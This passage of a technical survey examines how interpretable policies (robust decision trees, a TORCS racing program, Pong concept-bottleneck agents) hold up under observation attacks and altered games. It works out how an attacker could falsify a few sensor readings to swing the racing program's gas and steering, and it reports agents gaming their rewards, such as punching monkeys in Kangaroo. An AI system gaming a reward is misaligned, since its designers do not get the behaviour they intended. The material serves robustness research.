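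The gains were much smaller on some other datasets. On cod-rna, robust training lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points and increased the distance by 0.02. On diabetes, the robust single tree is 68.8% accurate, while always predicting the more common class would be about 65% accurate.

The choice of attack affects these figures as well. A black-box attack found an average distance of 0.168 for the ordinary digit ensemble, more than two and a half times the true distance. It came much closer for the single breast cancer tree, finding 0.189 when the true distance was 0.173.

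Shallow trees are not necessarily robust. Chen and colleagues varied the depth and number of ordinary trees on the digit data, and none of these ensembles was nearly as robust as the robustly trained ones. A small tree is easier to read, but its thresholds can still lie right next to the data.

The evidence may be clearer for the reverse effect, that training trees to be robust makes them simpler. In a later comparison on 13 datasets, described below, trees trained with Chen and colleagues' method had fewer tests than ordinary trees on 11 and were at least as robust on all 13. Chen and colleagues also found that robust training produced simpler boundaries on artificial data, probably because it avoids thresholds that split dense groups of examples.

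Decision trees can be trained for robustness without simulating an attacker. *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting* (Buijs, 2020) considers an attacker who disguises malicious inputs as harmless ones. Buijs's trees follow rules such as keeping the regions labelled harmless small and far from the malicious ones. His best single trees were on average 3.17% more accurate but 5.5% less robust than the best method that simulates attacks.

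### Many small changes or one large one

A linear rule and a tree fail in different ways. If a linear rule decides by the sign of a weighted sum that is currently a margin m away from zero, its L∞ radius has the same form as in the two-action Atari example:

radius = m / Σᵢ |wᵢ|

An attacker can influence a tree only through the features it tests, and it may test very few on any one path. For example, with 100 inputs, a linear rule might give each input a weight of 1 and have a margin of 5, while a tree might test only one input, which is 0.3 from its threshold.

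| Rule | Smallest change in the L∞ norm | Smallest change in the L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 100 inputs | 5 / 100 = 0.05 | 5 |
| Tree, one test | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The tree is six times as robust as the linear rule in the L∞ norm. In the L1 norm, the linear rule is far more robust, because its decision depends on many inputs while the tree's depends on only one. A defender who expects slight noise on every sensor might prefer the tree, and one who expects a single badly falsified sensor might prefer the linear rule.

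This helps to explain why one of Kantchelian and colleagues' two linear models, whose training favours a few large weights, was much easier to fool than the other, which had many small weights. Their tree ensembles did badly even in the L∞ norm, but an ensemble lacks the advantage of testing few inputs. A thousand trees of depth 4 can contain 15,000 tests, or about 19 for each pixel, so a slight change across the whole image can push many trees into a different leaf.

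### When a small model can be accurate and robust

*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) examines what properties data must have for a model to be small, accurate and robust at once. It begins with r-separated data, in which any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart in the L∞ norm. Some separation is necessary because no classifier can guarantee a robustness radius larger than half the distance between the closest such pair.

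Separated data can still require a large tree. If the data are r-separated and have d features, each between −1 and 1, then some tree of depth at most 6d/r classifies every training example correctly and is robust around those examples. But the number of nodes can grow exponentially with depth, and Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, every feature is −1 or 1, and the class depends on whether the number of positive features is odd or even. Examples from different classes are as far apart as they can be, yet any tree with accuracy 0.5 + a must have size at least a × 2ᵈ. With 20 features, 60% accuracy requires a tree of size about 105,000 or more.

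A small model requires a stronger condition, which is that a linear rule can separate the classes with a margin γ. Moshkovitz and colleagues scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. By the formula above, such a rule has an L∞ radius of at least γ on every example. They prove that under this condition there is always a single threshold test that is right noticeably more often than chance, by about γ/2. Combining many such tests gives the following bounds, where e is the error rate one is willing to accept:

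| Condition on the data | Model | Size | Guaranteed robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-separated | Tree | Depth at most 6d/r | Around the training examples |
| Linear margin γ | Ordinary tree (CART) | (1/e) to a power of order 1/γ² | None |
| Linear margin γ | Risk score | Of order log(1/e) / γ² tests | Radius γ/2 |

Neither of the last two sizes depends on the number of features. The ordinary tree has no guarantee because a small change in the first feature it tests may send the input to the other half of the tree, where the rules can be completely different.

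A risk score avoids this by applying the same tests to every input and adding up points. One example from Moshkovitz and colleagues predicts whether a bank's customer will open an account after a marketing call. The score starts at −7 and gains 4 points if the bank has called before, 4 if an employment indicator has dropped, and 2 for each of three other conditions. The prediction is yes if the total is above zero. Although it reads more like a short program, a risk score is technically a tree in which all the nodes at the same level apply the same test.

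The proof that a risk score can be robust is short:

1. Turn the features around where necessary, so that a higher value never counts against a yes.
2. Before training, lower every feature of each yes example by γ/2 and raise every feature of each no example by γ/2. The examples move towards each other, but a linear margin of γ/2 remains.
3. Train a risk score whose tests all have the form "feature at least θ" and all add points. Raising a feature can then never turn a yes into a no.
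4. If the score says yes to a lowered example, it also says yes to every input in which each feature is at least that high. These include everything within γ/2 of the original example. The same argument works in reverse for no.

A small model can be both accurate and robust when the classes have a good linear margin, although the theorem guarantees this for a risk score, not for trees in general. The margin on real data is often tiny. Moshkovitz and colleagues removed conflicting examples from 13 datasets until a linear rule could separate the rest, and the margin was still below 0.001 in six of them. For those six, the guaranteed radius is under 0.0005, and the bound on the number of tests is on the order of a million.

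The measured results are much better than that. The algorithm used fewer than 12 tests on every dataset and was the most robust of four methods, or tied for first, on 11 of the 13. Six of those 11 are ties with robust trees, mostly because any tree that splits a 0-or-1 feature at the midpoint has a radius of 0.5. The algorithm also lost a lot of accuracy on some datasets. On one about rating cars, its accuracy was 77%, compared with 97% for an ordinary tree. On diabetes, it had nearly twice the radius of the other models but an accuracy of only 65%, no better than always giving the more common answer. Like a policy that always moves down, a classifier that hardly ever changes its answer is robust because it mostly ignores its input.

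### Two trees that act alike

For a policy, where the thresholds lie matters more than the number of examples near them. Suppose an agent stands on one of the positions 0 to 5 and has to reach position 3, where the episode ends. It moves one step at a time and follows one of two trees:

```
Tree A: if x ≤ 2.5, move right; otherwise, move left
Tree B: if x ≤ 3, move right; otherwise, move left
```

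Without an attack, both take the shortest route from every starting position. They are equally short and equally easy to read. Their action radii differ:

| Position | Correct move | Action radius of A | Action radius of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 | Right | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | Right | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | Left | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | Left | 2.5 | 2 |

Suppose an attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.6. When the agent is at 2, the attacker reports 2.6, and tree A sends the agent left to 1. The highest possible reading there is 1.6, so the agent moves back to 2, and the attacker reports 2.6 again. The agent never arrives, although the attacker falsifies only every other reading. The same attacker cannot change the agent's moves under tree B, because the highest reading at 2 is 2.6 and the lowest at 4 is 3.4, and both are on the correct side of the threshold.

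The attacker can change tree A's answer at only one of the five positions, but every route from the left passes through that position, so the agent fails from three of the five starting positions. Tree A's accuracy under attack is still 80%, so it would look only slightly fragile if judged as a classifier. The mean radii, 1.7 for A and 1.8 for B, hardly show the difference between the two trees.

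Tree B withstands any budget below 1, and no fixed rule without memory can do better, whether it is a tree or a neural network. With a budget of 1, the attacker can report 3 whether the agent is at 2 or at 4, and those positions need opposite moves. Positions that need different moves are at least 2 apart, and the best possible radius is half that separation, which is 1. Tree B achieves this radius, while tree A achieves only 0.5.

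A training method could easily produce either tree. Chen and colleagues' method, for example, tries thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the training data. If the data contain only the positions where the agent has to move, the threshold between 2 and 4 is 3, which gives tree B. If the data also include the teacher's action at the goal, where it makes no difference, the threshold depends on that action. A left action moves the threshold to 2.5, which gives tree A, and a right action moves it to 3.5, which puts the weak point at position 4.

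Robust splitting would not fix this, because it treats the goal like any other example to classify correctly, and a threshold of 3 is not a candidate when position 3 is in the data. VIPER's weights could help, since they should drop the goal from the training set. A robust tree policy therefore seems to need both a split that lies away from the data and a measure of which states matter for the return.

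Research on neural policies suggests the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that simply applying adversarial training from classification was ineffective for many reinforcement learning tasks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* concludes that an agent needs both a function that is less sensitive to its inputs and a policy that accounts for false observations. Robust splitting only makes a tree less sensitive to its inputs.

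### The comparison that is missing

The obvious experiment is to run the same attacker against a tree policy and a neural policy on the same task and compare their returns. Searches of arXiv found no such study, and no tree policy trained against an attacker, though either may exist elsewhere.

Separate studies cover attacks on policies, training of tree policies, and robust training of tree classifiers. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* attacks policies for cart-pole, acrobot, mountain car and a moon-landing task, all of which other researchers have also solved with trees, but its policies are all neural and its attack needs a gradient. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) train whole trees directly on the reward and get results competitive with imitation learning, but their aim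 is to make policies readable, not resistant to attack. Vos had earlier developed a robust training method for tree classifiers, which Buijs describes in his thesis.

The same gap appears in the work of Hongge Chen, who led the robust splitting paper and co-led the paper on the state-adversarial decision process. His doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning Models and Their Applications* (Chen, 2021), covers robust trees in one chapter and robust reinforcement learning in another, and the reinforcement learning chapter uses training methods for neural networks.

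A fair version of the experiment would have to give both policies the same inputs, such as the four numbers that describe a cart and its pole. It would need an attacker that works without gradients, such as the learned adversary from the robot experiments, trained separately against each policy. It would also have to include a robustly trained tree and a robustly trained network, because otherwise a tree's fragility could come just from a misplaced threshold, as it did with tree A.

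## A racing program: blocked sensors and unfamiliar tracks

Research on programs has come slightly closer than research on trees to a direct comparison with neural policies under disturbance. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural policy to drive a simulated racing car and searched for a short program that imitates it. They then blocked two sensors at random while each policy drove. The program got between 12 and 94 times as far as the network before crashing. It also completed laps on tracks it had never driven, where the network crashed. Other researchers have since found a different explanation for the program's success on unfamiliar tracks, which may also partly explain the result with blocked sensors.

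### A search guided by a network

The policy drives a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. At each step, it reads 29 sensors and sets the gas pedal and steering. Searching for a program by reward alone rarely works, because a small edit to a program can change its return erratically and most programs cannot drive the car at all.

Verma and colleagues narrow the search with a template, which they call a sketch. It allows programs that test sensor readings to choose between PID controllers, a standard engineering tool for holding a quantity at a target value. The output of such a controller has three terms:

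output = c₁ × (target − latest reading) + c₂ × (sum of target − reading over the five latest readings) + c₃ × (previous reading − latest reading)

The first term responds to the current error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to how fast the reading is changing. The template leaves open the sensors, the coefficients and the tests.

A neural policy trained with DDPG guides the rest of the search:

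1. The neural policy drives a lap, and the algorithm records the sensor readings and the actions.
2. The algorithm generates a pool of programs that fit the template and roughly imitate these actions. It races each one and starts from the one with the highest reward.
3. The current program drives a lap. For every situation it meets, the algorithm records what the neural policy would have done and adds this to the collection.
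4. The algorithm lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tunes their coefficients to bring their actions as close as possible to the neural policy's.
5. The closest program becomes the current one, and the search returns to step 3 until the reward stops improving.

This is neurally directed program search. Like VIPER, which distils networks into trees, it collects the situations that the imitator reaches. The lap times below, in seconds, show what each part contributes.

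| Policy | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy | 54.3 | 109.7 |
| Program, full method | 61.6 | 158.9 |
| Program with no "if" tests | 61.6 | 165.1 |
| Program found without the neural policy | 127.1 | None within 12 hours |
| Program found without step 3 | None within 12 hours | None within 12 hours |
| Program found without the template | None within 12 hours | None within 12 hours |

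The full method's program is 13% slower than its teacher on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. The template also contains a good deal of human knowledge, because whoever wrote it already knew that PID controllers can drive a car.

### The acceleration rule

For Aalborg, the search produced this rule for the gas pedal, rewritten here in plainer notation:

```
if −0.001 < position < 0.001: target = 0.44
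otherwise: target = 0.40

gas = 3.97 × (target − latest rpm)
    + 0.01 × (sum of target − rpm over the five latest readings)
    + 48.79 × (previous rpm − latest rpm)
```

Here rpm is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and position is the car's distance from the centre line. TORCS scales the position so that the edges of the track lie at −1 and 1, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018). The pedal runs from 0 (no gas) to 1 (full gas), according to *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013), the manual for a TORCS competition. The simulator clips values outside that range.

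Suppose the car is off the centre line and the engine speed is steady at 0.35. The first term is 3.97 × 0.05, or about 0.20, the second is almost zero and the third is zero, so the program presses the pedal a fifth of the way. If the next reading is 0.36, the third term becomes −0.49 and the total falls to −0.33, so the program gives no gas. The rule works much like cruise control with a strong reaction to sudden changes.

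The position test has little effect. On a track 10 metres wide, the first branch applies only within 5 millimetres of the centre line, and switching branches changes the output by only 0.16. An attacker could easily flip the test with a false position reading but would gain little.

Steering uses one PID controller, with a target position of 0 and coefficients of 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. The complete driver therefore uses two of its 29 sensors. It ignores the 19 that measure the distance to the edge of the track in different directions, so it can't slow down for a bend before reaching it. This probably explains much of the time it loses on Aalborg.

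### What happened when sensors failed

For the blocked-sensor test, Verma and colleagues declared the engine-speed and position sensors defective because they knew the program depended on them. During the race, a defective sensor returned either the correct reading or, with a fixed probability, a null reading. The table shows how far each policy drove before it crashed.

| Track | Probability of blocking | Neural policy | Program |
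|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The result is more impressive because these two sensors are the only ones whose failure could affect the program. Reading the code confirms that blocking the other 27 would change nothing. Even so, the program did not cope well in absolute terms. With half its readings missing, it crashed a little over halfway round Aalborg's 2,588-metre lap.

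The table gives a single distance for each case and doesn't show how much it varied between races. The paper doesn't explain how either policy turned a null reading into a number, which could matter a great deal. If null meant zero, a car at position 0.1 would appear to jump to the centre line whenever the sensor failed. The third steering term would then change by 5, when full lock is 1. It is surprising that a program with such a rule drove almost two kilometres. Perhaps its code skipped missing readings or reused the last valid one, while the network had to use whatever number it received. If so, part of the difference would come from how each policy handled missing data.

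The failures were also random, whereas an attacker could wait for a bend and block the position sensor there. An attacker could instead replace a reading with a plausible false one, and a program that skips missing readings would accept it. The test shows that the program tolerated unreliable sensors much better than this network did, but it doesn't measure return under attack.

### Slower laps, smoother steering and new tracks

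The program steers far more gently than its teacher network. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of its steering commands over a race was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the network. On Aalborg, the figures were 0.25 and 0.90. Steering commands in TORCS range from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.90 means the network spent most of the race near full lock, left or right.

Verma and colleagues then ran both policies, without retraining, on tracks of comparable difficulty.

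| Trained on | New track | Program's lap time | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | 100.6 s | Crashed after 1,608 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 111.6 s | Crashed after 1,902 m |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | 196.7 s | Crashed after 1,688 m |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 199.8 s | Crashed after 3,232 m |

The network crashed near the finish line at Ruudskogen, where a lap is 3,274 metres, but the program completed all four tracks.

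*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) reports less clear-cut results from a larger experiment, which repeated the training 25 times on each of five tracks. On every track, programs from the 2018 method, their neural teachers and trees from VIPER all crashed in exactly the same share of runs, from 24% on the easiest track to 92% on Alpine 2.

The 2019 method, PROPEL, starts from a simple hand-written controller that is very slow but never crashed. It repeatedly trains a network to correct the current program, then distils the program and network together into a new program. These programs crashed in only 4% to 16% of runs on their training tracks. On new tracks, most of the programs' runs finished a lap in 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track, while most of the neural policies' runs did so in two. That comparison somewhat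 overstates the programs' advantage, because on two of the five training tracks most of the networks had not learned to drive the track they were trained on. Without those two training tracks, 12 combinations remain, and most runs finished a lap in five of them for the programs and two for the networks.

### Rewarding the network for caution

A slow car gets around an unfamiliar bend more easily than a fast one. In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a re-analysis first released in 2025, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues tested whether speed could explain the program's success on new tracks. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training tasks.) They trained DDPG policies on the same two tracks but halved one reward weight, from 1.0 to 0.5, which made the policies drive more slowly.

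Of 30 networks trained this way on CG-Speedway-1, 13 learned to complete a lap. Of those 13, 76% also completed CG track 2 and 69% completed E-Road. Only 4 of 15 networks learned Aalborg, but all four also completed Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen. With the original reward, all three networks trained on each track crashed on the new tracks, as in 2018.

A neural policy can therefore handle the new tracks, and much of the original gap came from what the reward encouraged. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs would transfer less well if the search found faster ones. If so, the program was safer partly because it was too simple to learn to drive at the car's limit.

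The programs are still modestly more reliable. The percentages above exclude the 17 networks that never learned the first track, so a new training run on CG-Speedway-1 had only about a 30% chance of producing a network that could complete E-Road. Programs from the 2018 method succeeded in all three runs in the re-analysis, but three runs are too few for a precise comparison. In the 25 runs of 2019, the method often failed when its teacher did.

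### Fewer inputs on a grid, and a tight parking space

Karel is a set of tasks in which a simulated robot moves around a grid, for instance to climb stairs or escape a maze. Speed plays no part in them. Earlier researchers trained policies on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and tested them on grids of 100 by 100, where programs did much better than networks. But the programs could check only the cells around the robot, while one of the networks received the whole grid. Another network had the same restricted view as the programs and an LSTM for memory.

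Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, plain network the restricted view and added the robot's last action. On the staircase, a robot going up and one going down can have identical surroundings, and the last action tells them apart. This network generalised to the large grids and did better than the programs. A restricted view also makes simple rules easier to learn, such as following the right-hand wall out of a maze. With the whole grid as input, a network can learn to rely on details that happen to predict the right action in small mazes but not in large ones.

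The parking task was hard for both kinds of policy. A car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The gap was 12.0 to 13.5 in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. The programs here are state machines, which switch between a few simple driving modes. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 DQN networks, and tested each from 100 starting states.

| Measure | Programs: training / test | Networks: training / test |
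|---|---|---|
| Average share of starts solved | 26% / 16% | 86% / 18% |
| Share of policies that solved all 100 | 6% / 6% | 40% / 0% |

The average network did slightly better than the average program in the tighter gap. But two of the 30 programs solved every start in both settings, and no network did. A designer who can train many policies and keep the best would prefer the programs.

Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that a class of policies transfers to new tasks if it contains a policy that works on them and the training method can find that policy. To show a task where programs should have a real advantage, they built a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works. A language model wrote a program that solved every test maze, while a network with memory solved about a tenth. However, the program reads the position of every wall and of the goal directly from the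 simulator, although the task description assumes an agent that senses only nearby cells. If the network had only that limited view, the comparison has the same flaw that the researchers found in the earlier Karel experiments.

They did not repeat the blocked-sensor test, so nobody knows whether a cautious network would have done better there. Speed seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a car that crashes 21 metres from the start has had little time to accelerate. The number of inputs is a more plausible cause, since a network trained to combine 29 readings may react unpredictably when two of them take values that never occurred in training. A fairer test would include a network that receives only engine speed and position, and another trained with missing readings.

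### Reading the program as an attacker

An attacker who has the program can see which two sensors to falsify and can use the coefficients to calculate the size of the effect. Within one branch of the acceleration rule, collecting the terms for each engine-speed reading gives its total weight. Suppose the attacker wants more gas and can change each of the five latest readings by up to 0.01, which is 1% of the scale.

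| Reading | Weight in the output | Attacker's error | Shift in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | −(3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79) = −52.77 | −0.01 | +0.5277 |
| Previous | 48.79 − 0.01 = 48.78 | +0.01 | +0.4878 |
| Three older ones | −0.01 each | −0.01 each | +0.0003 in total |
| All five | | | +1.0158 |

The total is about 1, the full travel of the pedal. With the engine steady at 0.35, the output without an attack is 0.20. The attacker can raise it to 1.22, which the simulator clips to full gas, or lower it to −0.81, which means no gas. Almost all of the effect comes from the two latest readings. The steering rule is equally sensitive, since errors of 0.01 in the position readings shift its output by 1.01. The acceleration rule for CG-Speedway-1 has different coefficients, but the same errors shift its output by 1.04.

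This calculation needs no queries or gradient, and it is exact until the simulator clips the output. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the network, so the program's sensitivity is not evidence that the program is easier to attack than the network.

Because the program has so few inputs, an attacker who chooses the errors can do only a little more damage than random errors would. If each error is 0.01 with a random sign, the program's output typically shifts by 0.72, and choosing the signs makes the shift only 1.4 times as large. For a linear rule with 28,224 equally weighted pixels, as many as an Atari policy receives, choosing the signs makes the shift 168 times as large. Tests with random noise are therefore a much better guide to how far an attacker could shift a single action of this program than a single action of an Atari network. Any policy with so few inputs, including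 a small network, would share this advantage.

The owner can use the same arithmetic to check claims about the program. Verma and colleagues proved that if the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, two successive gas outputs differ by less than 0.49. This matches the coefficients, since 52.77 × 0.006 is 0.32 and a switch of branch adds 0.16, for a total of 0.48. For steering, they state a limit of 0.11 under the same condition on position, but neither of the steering rules they print satisfies it. If the position is steady and then changes by 0.005, either rule's output changes by about 0.25. Nobody could have spotted such a discrepancy by hand in a network of several layers, some 600 units wide.

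The shift of 1 bounds the change in a single action, but not the effect on the distance driven. The program uses each false reading twice, first as the latest reading and one step later as the previous one, with nearly the opposite weight. An attacker who forces more gas at one step therefore forces less at the next, unless another false reading cancels the effect. A constant error of −0.01 raises the output by only 0.04. A constant error of 0.01 in position makes the car follow a line 1% of the way from the centre to the edge, which is harmless.

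Alternating errors are more promising for the attacker because the pedal output is clipped. In the example where the output without an attack is 0.20, the pedal would switch between full gas and none at every step, so its average would rise to 0.50. The engine would then speed up, and the rule would respond by lowering its output. Whether the car would leave the track depends on the engine, the tyres and the next bend, which the program doesn't include.

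## Pong with a changed opponent: policies built on named concepts

The computer-controlled opponent in Atari's Pong follows the ball up and down with a slight delay, so an agent can place its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered that trained policies do this. They noticed it while reading a tree policy that chose its actions from named quantities, such as the distance between the two paddles, and then found the same weakness in neural policies.

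### Following the opponent instead of the ball

To measure how closely the opponent follows the ball, Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, where 1 means that either height predicts the other exactly. In the ordinary game, the two rules below therefore nearly always choose the same action, and the reward gives a learning algorithm little reason to prefer the first:

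```
Intended rule: move up if the ball is above the paddle, otherwise down
Shortcut: move up if the opponent is above the paddle, otherwise down
```

The shortcut may even be easier to learn, because the ball flickers on the Atari screen.

Two altered versions of the game show which rule an agent uses. In one, the opponent plays as before but is invisible. This is a crude observation attack, because the true state stays the same. In the other, a "lazy" opponent stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. The agent's observations are accurate, but the opponent behaves differently than it did in training. Suppose the lazy opponent hits the ball at height 60 and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 140. An agent that uses the shortcut waits at 60 and misses by 80 pixels, about half the height of the court. If the ball flies straight across, the same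 agent still returns it.

A neural policy scored 16.4 out of 21, and a tree policy, which was much easier to read, scored 17.2. When the opponent was hidden, both played about as badly as a random agent, which loses nearly every point.

### From the screen to a named quantity

The tree is the last stage of what Delfosse and colleagues call a successive concept bottleneck agent, which chooses an action in three steps:

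1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with the type, size, colour, and current and previous position of each.
2. Functions written by people compute relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between ball and paddle or the speed of an object.
3. A decision tree picks an action from these quantities.

Reinforcement learning trains only the last step. A small network with two layers of 64 units learns to act on the relations, and VIPER then distils the network into a tree. The first two steps are the bottleneck, because the tree can use only the information about the screen that is on their lists.

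The second step matters more for a tree than for a network. When Delfosse and colleagues left out the relations, the tree policies got worse on six of nine Atari games, while the small networks got clearly worse on only one. A network can learn to subtract one height from another, but a tree that tests one input at a time cannot.

After the same 20 million frames of training, the concept policies matched or beat pixel-based neural policies on most of the nine games. However, they had the advantage of almost perfect information, because their object extractor, OCAtari, reads positions from the game's memory rather than from an image.

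### Reading the tree and removing the opponent

For any frame, a person can follow the tests that led the tree to its action. In Pong, the tests used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led Delfosse and colleagues to look more closely at how the opponent moves, and then to hide the opponent.

Researchers usually inspect a neural policy with an importance map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the decision. For Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a policy that plays properly. The maps show which pixels matter but not how the policy uses them, so they could not reveal that the policy was using the opponent to locate the ball.

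To correct the concept policy, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained it again. They report the scores with a hidden opponent only in a graph, so the table describes them in words.

| Policy | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy, from pixels | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| Concept policy, all objects | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
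| Concept policy, opponent deleted | 17.5 | Still plays well |

The corrected policy does well against a hidden opponent by design, because it receives the same inputs whether or not the opponent is visible. Its score of 17.5 in the ordinary game is more informative, because it shows that ignoring the opponent did not lower performance. By contrast, the runner in the wrestling-robot experiments became much weaker when it could not observe a normal opponent, but nobody had retrained it to play without that information.

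Hiding the opponent exposes the shortcut just as clearly in a neural policy, so the test doesn't require a readable policy. But someone first has to suspect that the policy relies on the opponent, and here that suspicion came from reading the tree. Deleting an input is also easier when it has a name. With a neural policy that plays from pixels, the owner would have to erase the opponent's paddle from every frame or change the game used for training.

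### When the person is wrong

Reading a policy can also reveal a flaw in the reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The concept policy's tree showed that the policy had learned to punch monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the child, and the retrained policy completed the level every time. Its score also rose from 2,777 to 4,050.

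Skiing counts the gates that the skier has passed but gives the reward for them only at the end of the run, so agents rarely learn to aim for them. The first correction added a reward based on the distance to the two flags of the next gate, but the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. A second added reward, for speed, got it moving again. The final policy scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without the corrections and −4,336 for a human player.

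Deleting concepts can also make a policy perform worse. On Boxing, the policy scored 97 with the full list of concepts but 69 with the shorter list that the researchers considered sufficient. The shorter list left out the boxers' previous positions, so the policy could no longer detect which way its opponent was moving. That may explain the lower score, although the experiment did not test each deletion separately. A readable policy is easier to correct, but the person correcting it still has to know which concepts matter.

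### Simplified games that trained policies fail

The lazy opponent became part of *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a larger collection of Atari games altered by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. To make the Pong opponent lazy, the program keeps writing the opponent's old height back into memory while the ball moves towards the agent.

A neural policy trained with PPO on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. A neural policy trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1 against it. The altered game is therefore no harder to learn, and a neural policy can learn to play without the shortcut if it doesn't work during training.

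Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the collection to 224 variations of 33 games. By "intelligence" they mean only the ability to adapt when a familiar task becomes simpler. A change counts as a simplification if people's scores do not fall, so added difficulty cannot explain a policy's failure on the changed game.

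The table shows some of their results, with those for the ordinary game before the arrow and those for the altered game after it. IMPALA is a training method that spreads play over many machines. The object masks are pictures that show only where the objects are, without colours or background.

| Game and change | PPO from pixels | IMPALA from pixels | PPO from object masks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
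| Boxing: player turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → 96 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 256 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → 12 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stand still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 290 → 4 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

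Object masks protect a policy from colour changes almost by definition, as long as the system that produces them still recognises recoloured objects, such as a red boxer. They help much less when the gameplay changes. On Freeway, the policy with masks stopped scoring once the cars stood still, although crossing the road had become trivial. The tree-based concept policies had the smallest average drop in performance of all the agents, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games that people also played. But Blüml and colleagues found that most gameplay changes still caused large drops for every kind of object-based policy.

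Two of the Pong results complicate the shortcut explanation, because they show that a policy can see the opponent's paddle and evidently not have to depend on it. The policy with object masks still had the paddle in view, yet it scored 12 against the lazy opponent. IMPALA, which plays from pixels, dropped only from 9 to 6. It is unclear why IMPALA depends on the paddle less. Its larger network is one possible reason, but the paper describes the PPO network inconsistently, once as the older, smaller kind and once as the kind IMPALA uses. If the second description is correct, the network can't be the whole explanation.

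If the Kangaroo policy earned its points by punching monkeys, that behavior could no longer earn points once the monkeys were gone. The failure would then come from what the policy was rewarded for learning, not from misreading the screen, so object-based inputs would not prevent it.

### How far the human comparison goes

People practised one ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its altered version for another 15. The final analysis covers 128 people and one variation of each of 15 games. Scores rose on the altered version in 13 games, fell slightly in one, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze walls had moved.

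Several features of the study widen the gap between people and policies. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. The human players played the altered game last, after half an hour of practice, so some of their improvement may come from experience. They also read a description of the game's goal first, while the policies had only the reward to learn from. The example description in the paper even includes the change ("All cars are stopped").

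People were also poor at several of the games. In Pong they lost by 15 points on average, and since nobody can lose by more than 21, their scores had little room to fall. After its collapse, PPO scored −15 against the lazy opponent, not far below the human average of −12.2, and the margins of error overlap. The study still establishes that a high score in the ordinary game is little guide to how a policy chooses its actions. The drops on Freeway and Frostbite are far too large for the study's design to explain.

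### A fixed change is not an attacker

A person designs a HackAtari variation once and applies it to every policy, whereas an attacker like those in the earlier cases looks for whatever harms one particular policy most. A policy's score on a fixed variation is therefore an upper limit on what it would score against the worst opponent. The mask policy scored 12 against the lazy opponent, but it could score lower against an opponent trained to beat it.

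Such an opponent could easily exploit the Pong shortcut. After returning the ball, it can move its paddle anywhere until the ball comes back, and a policy that follows the opponent would follow it away from the ball. Most of the neural policies lost heavily even against the lazy opponent, which does not try to mislead them. Neither HackAtari paper trains a hostile opponent, but the method that Gleave and colleagues used on the simulated wrestlers would apply directly.

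Deleting the opponent from the list of objects rules out this trick, and anyone can confirm that by reading the list. But the policy may still depend on the built-in opponent's weaknesses, which a list of inputs wouldn't show. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the corrected policy wins by returning steep shots that the built-in opponent struggles to catch, and a better opponent might catch them.

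### Attacking the concepts themselves

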